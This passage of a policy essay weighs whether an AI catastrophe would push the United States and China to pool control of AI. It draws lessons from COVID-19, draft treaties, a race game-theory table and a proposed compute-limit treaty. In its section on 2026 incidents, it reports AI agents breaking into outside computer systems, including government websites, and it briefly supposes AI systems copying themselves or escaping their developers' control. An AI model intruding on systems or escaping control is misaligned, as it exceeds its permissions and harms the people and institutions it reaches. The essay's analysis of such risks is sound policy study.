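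Soares's pessimism comes mostly from his second step, that AI is much harder to restrict than virus research, and less from what happened after COVID-19. If capable states would pool control of AI only 10 percent of the time and incapable ones 1 percent, the chance of pooled control would have been below 5 percent even before the pandemic.

### Would treaties drafted in advance help?

Wilkinson and colleagues agree that the response to COVID-19 failed, but they think that preparation could improve the result after an AI crisis. One of their main proposals is to have "off-the-shelf" treaties ready, because governments in an emergency have no time to negotiate from nothing. Such a treaty would need three features:

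- States would agree beforehand on its scope, main duties and language, and in general terms on how to deal with violations.
- It would consist of separate parts, so that governments could use the ones that fitted the crisis and amend them later.
- Existing bodies would be ready to monitor and enforce it, alone or alongside new ones.

Governments would also agree on "red lines", levels or kinds of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger procedures such as reporting the threat.

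Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it, and having that draft sped up the final agreement. The example shows that a draft can save time once governments want to agree, but no sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it doesn't show that a crisis makes them want to. Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed in 2013 to work together on reducing these gases, and the Protocol already had rules, a fund and decades of practice.

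Chernobyl is a better example of preparation helping after a disaster, because existing guidelines sped up two conventions, but those conventions required little of governments. More demanding proposals, such as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Independent Panel's call for WHO inspections, were also ready but failed because governments did not want to accept them.

A draft treaty therefore helps only if governments are willing to sign one. Suppose a crisis has a 20 percent chance of making the leading powers willing to pool control. If they are willing, they finish a treaty before attention fades 30 percent of the time without a draft and 80 percent of the time with one. Having a draft then raises the chance of success from 6 to 16 percent. If the chance that they are willing is only 2 percent, a draft raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Drafting costs so little compared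 with the damage from a catastrophe that even the smaller gain could justify it, but most of the uncertainty is about whether governments would be willing.

Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by suggesting that officials can draft the treaty in calm conditions and leave the hardest questions, including enforcement, funding and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve it and bring it into force. This makes drafting easier, but governments must then settle the most divisive points during the emergency. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement similarly left an annex to be finished later, which has held up the whole treaty.

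Preparation could still make governments more willing to accept investigations, because the rules are easier to accept before an accident. At that point no government knows whether it will be the one investigated, so each can weigh the benefit of inspecting others against a small chance of embarrassment. Afterwards, a government that expects blame has a strong reason to refuse. However, states did not take the opportunity to agree on such rules in advance when they rewrote the health regulations after SARS.

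The pandemic record supports having emergency powers in force before a crisis more than it supports having drafts ready. The EU already had an emergency procedure in 2020 and WHO had no equivalent, which is partly why the EU acted so much faster. Wilkinson and colleagues make a related proposal to extend the Financial Stability Board's existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, which would not require a new treaty. However, governments would have to grant any stronger powers before a crisis, and the paper assumes that the United States and China will not do so now. It describes its approach as "second-best" and accepts that preparation guarantees nothing.

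## Which differences between AI and a pandemic matter for pooled control?

The United States and China both want more capable AI, which earns money for their companies and may strengthen their armed forces, whereas no government wanted COVID-19. This difference makes pooled control harder for AI than it was for vaccines, though some other differences make it easier.

| Feature | COVID-19 | AI | Effect on pooling |
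|---|---|---|---|
| What governments want | To be rid of the virus | To have the technology | Harder |
| The scarce good | Masks and vaccines, which protect people | The capability, which is also the source of the danger | Harder |
| Who has to agree | Many countries and vaccine buyers | At first, mainly the United States and China | Easier |
| Protection at home | Vaccines and closed borders helped rich countries | Good defences against some attacks, perhaps none against a system nobody controls | Easier if governments think they cannot protect themselves |
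| Evidence of the cause | Missing patient, market and laboratory records | Computer logs, if their owner releases them | Unclear |
| Speed | Weeks to spread | Possibly hours | Harder once the event has begun |
| How long the threat lasts | It faded as people gained immunity | A system could keep operating or return | Unclear |
| Existing world body | WHO, with binding rules | Forums for discussion | Harder |

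### Would governments rather race or hold back?

A government that kept its vaccines protected its own people but gained little power over anyone else, whereas a lead in AI might bring both protection and power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, for instance by making an enemy's nuclear deterrent useless, and that governments understand this.

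Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make a race irrational. A rival that expected to lose its security for good might attack the data centres before the system was ready. A system that could defeat a superpower would also endanger its developers' own country if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their country's democratic institutions. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds such a system, and should race only if it expects the other to.

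In this invented example, the first number is the value of each result to country A and the second its value to country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does best to race if B races, but to hold back if B holds back, because winning the race carries a large risk of losing control. A should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above about 43 percent (10p > 6p + 3(1 − p), so p > 3/7). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Inspection helps because it gives each side grounds to trust the other.

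But suppose both governments expect the winner to control its system easily, and value winning alone at 12 instead of 6. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over surplus vaccine.

A deadlier virus did not change the decision in the vaccine example, but an AI catastrophe might, because it could change how much governments value winning. If a company lost control of its own system, leaders might see that being first was dangerous. But if a rival used AI to shut down a power grid, leaders might conclude that they needed better AI as soon as possible. The type of catastrophe could matter more than the number of deaths.

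Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to come from malicious use, malfunctions or society's dependence on a few systems. They warn that one kind can lead to another, as when a cyberattack might cause a market panic. In the first days of a crisis, governments might not know which kind they faced.

American officials have mostly responded to the danger of AI by wanting to stay ahead. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A virus is separate from its vaccine, but a government may see advanced AI as both the threat and the protection, so fear of AI can be a reason to build more of it.

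The trust dilemma also depends on AI producing a sudden leap in military power. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Governments would then have less to fear from losing the race, but also less reason to give up a profitable technology.

### Fewer parties, but the wrong ones

COVAX failed partly because dozens of rich buyers could each make their own contracts. An agreement on AI could start with two governments, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries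 stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another country might catch up in a couple of years, which would give the two governments time to bring others in.

The supply of chips is also concentrated. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A data centre with thousands of these chips is expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so it is easier to find than a virus in a laboratory freezer.

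However, vaccine production was also concentrated, and that did not lead governments to share. The small number of parties in AI is an advantage only if both leading rivals want an agreement, and it may be temporary. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they were allowed to buy because China was trying to develop its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

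The most important difference may be whether rich countries can protect themselves, which in the case of AI depends on the threat. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. A government that believed this would have a stronger reason to pool control than any government had in 2020, when rich countries could protect themselves with vaccines and closed borders. But a country with well-defended computers suffers less from ordinary hacking than its neighbours do, and can reasonably decide to look after itself.

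Containing an AI system that copied itself between computers would depend on the least secure country, as containing the virus did at the start. Rich countries would have a reason to pay for better security in poorer ones. Before 2020, they mostly did not pay for laboratories and contact tracing in those countries, although they had a similar reason to do so.

### Logs and speed

Nobody has found a record of how the coronavirus reached its first human host. AI companies can log a system's instructions, its actions and the computers it contacted, so investigators might establish the cause of an incident within days. But the company under suspicion usually holds the logs. It could blame the customer who gave the instructions, and the customer could blame a thief who had copied the model. A government protecting the company would have the same reasons to withhold records as China had over the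 Wuhan laboratories.

AI carries a greater risk of misunderstanding between rivals than a pandemic does. A government might have to decide within hours whether an AI incident was an act of war, which no government had to do with COVID-19. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a case in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

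Diplomacy was too slow even for a pandemic, and software can attack many targets in a single night. Governments could negotiate afterwards, but only powers already in force would help during the attack. AI has no world body like WHO, and the nearest equivalent is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly discussion first held in July 2026 and due to be held again in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

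An AI threat might also continue for months if nobody could fully remove the system. This could hold governments' attention longer than the pandemic did and give them a reason to finish a treaty. But the system could also damage the communications and finances they would need to negotiate one.

### What pooled control of AI would require

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is one of the most detailed descriptions of pooled control of AI. Its aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Existing AI systems would remain in use. The treaty would work as follows:

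1. It limits training, the process that gives a model its abilities. The limits count the basic arithmetic operations a training run uses. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone who uses more than 10²² needs approval and accepts monitoring.
2. Intelligence agencies and police find the AI chips that already exist, and authorities track new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
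3. Inspectors get continuing physical access to the chips, to check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices inside the chips might later replace some of these inspections.
4. Governments ban research that would make general AI systems more capable or help people evade the controls. They check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.
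5. Members answer violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and can then escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower one in about a week, so someone with a small, legal set of chips could still break the monitoring rule.

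The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret it. They cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵). Anyone could then train it without approval. If such progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, invented in 2017, brought a gain worth about two years of ordinary progress.

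### What the United States and China would give up

Both countries would give up the profits and scientific benefits of more capable models. They would also let a rival check their data centres and question their researchers, at the risk of exposing military and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks, along with the danger that governments would use the monitoring to control their own citizens. They think letting a few people own a superintelligence would be more dangerous.

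The two powers would not lose the same things, though.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Position in AI | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to train models as large as those American companies already have |
| Companies | Expected revenue from the next generation of models | Room for its AI and chip industries to catch up |
| Secrecy | Foreign checks on private data centres and staff | Outside access to training and models, which its government has refused so far |
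| Freedom of action | The use of chip exports as a weapon against China | The option of a secret state project |

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the treaty. China could object that the treaty would preserve much of that lead, because American companies could keep using large models that Chinese companies would no longer be allowed to match. Negotiators could raise the limits or agree to share access to existing models, but either change would require the American government to help its rival.

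The order of the steps could also cause trouble, as it did with the survey of Soviet uranium in the Baruch Plan. China would reveal early on where its chips were. If the treaty then collapsed, the United States would know more about Chinese data centres and would still have more chips than China. Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle their chips and chip factories, so that a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to keep existing uses of AI.

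The treaty would reach the fifth level of the scale, inspection, for the two leading powers. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A council of two could hardly overrule either member, but it could impose decisions on all other states, which would put them at the sixth level. The UN Charter divides power in a similar way.

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for this treaty, and that neither power was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough. But leaders would first have to accept that estimate, which experts dispute, and a government that accepted it could still distrust the inspectors.

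### Would a joint project be easier?

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that states build advanced AI together through a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop it.

A joint project is attractive because it would give each member a share of advanced AI, while a halt would require governments to give it up in return for safety. But members would still have to stop everyone else from building it, so they would need nearly all the chip tracking and inspections that a halt requires. They would also have to decide where to put the computers, whom to employ, and who could use the results for what. A host country might seize the project, or a member's staff might copy the model and take it home.

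The pandemic suggests that, without a ban on national projects, governments that joined a shared AI project would probably send their best people and chips to the laboratories they controlled. Rich governments bypassed COVAX, which let them buy vaccines elsewhere, while EU members mostly kept to a scheme that restricted separate deals.

Scher and colleagues object for a different reason, arguing that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that an international body would not know either. They would consider a closely monitored joint project only after a long halt, as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

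### What the incidents of 2026 have produced

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside computer systems, including government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The companies responded first. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering all other training and tool use by its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October.

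These pauses modestly support the hope that warning shots make companies more careful. The companies gave up time in a competitive market, whereas the large vaccine makers made no comparable sacrifice. But no outside body ordered the pauses, and the companies could decide when to end them.

The American government relied on voluntary promises. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that President Trump ordered officials in June to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and that in August the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls on models, a team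 to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by the board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time. The accord involves only one government, so it pools no authority between states.

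The United States and China acted together within months, but did little. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 25 September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that one uses "SI" and the other "AI". In both, the stated purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

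In November the two governments were still creating the channel. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Bessent said in a speech that it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value would depend on who answered at each end and what counted as an incident, such as a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

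Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A treaty would need control over chips for verification, but the United States was using that control to stay ahead of China.

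The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

All this is information sharing, the first level of the scale. It resembles the duty to warn neighbours that states accepted in a convention after Chernobyl, but it is not legally binding. The incidents are also only part of the reason for it. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues recommended crisis channels like the Cold War hotline.

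### Why these incidents are a weak test

The hypothesis concerns catastrophes, and the incidents of 2026 caused no mass deaths, so even states that would pool control after a catastrophe had little reason to do so after these incidents. Suppose such states would fail to pool control after incidents this small 97 percent of the time, and other states 99 percent of the time. An observer who initially saw a 30 percent chance that states would pool control after a catastrophe would lower it only to 29.6 percent after seeing them fail to do so in 2026.

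The incidents give some indication of governments' starting positions. Two rivals agreed fairly quickly to warn each other, while one of them rejected international regulation and tightened its restrictions on the other. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but Chan still thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. A government that thinks it is ahead can talk at less risk, but it would also lose the most if development halted.

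Some experts still expect a worse event to change this. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes in war would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or escalate a war. That work would be useful even if he is wrong that a catastrophe would force governments to reconsider.

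### What probably carries over from the pandemic

Fear of blame would probably discourage governments from opening their laboratories, as it did in the pandemic. Closed laboratories would be a bigger obstacle to halting AI training, which depends on inspection, than they were to sharing vaccines, which governments could have done without letting anyone in. Governments would also probably agree on warnings and consultation first and postpone decisions about enforcement.

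The competition for scarce medical goods during the pandemic probably has no exact equivalent in AI. A halt to AI training would not take away anything patients were already using, and much of the burden would come later, as with the EU's recovery fund. But companies and investors who expected to profit from new models would be well organised to oppose it. The first agreement would not need the consent of nearly 200 governments, although the countries outside it would eventually have to obey rules they had not written.

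Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would strike the leading powers together, hold their attention or convince them that they could not protect themselves. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, leaders might not trust any national measure, and a shared body could then look safer than acting alone. But if they thought better AI of their own would protect them, they would probably build it.
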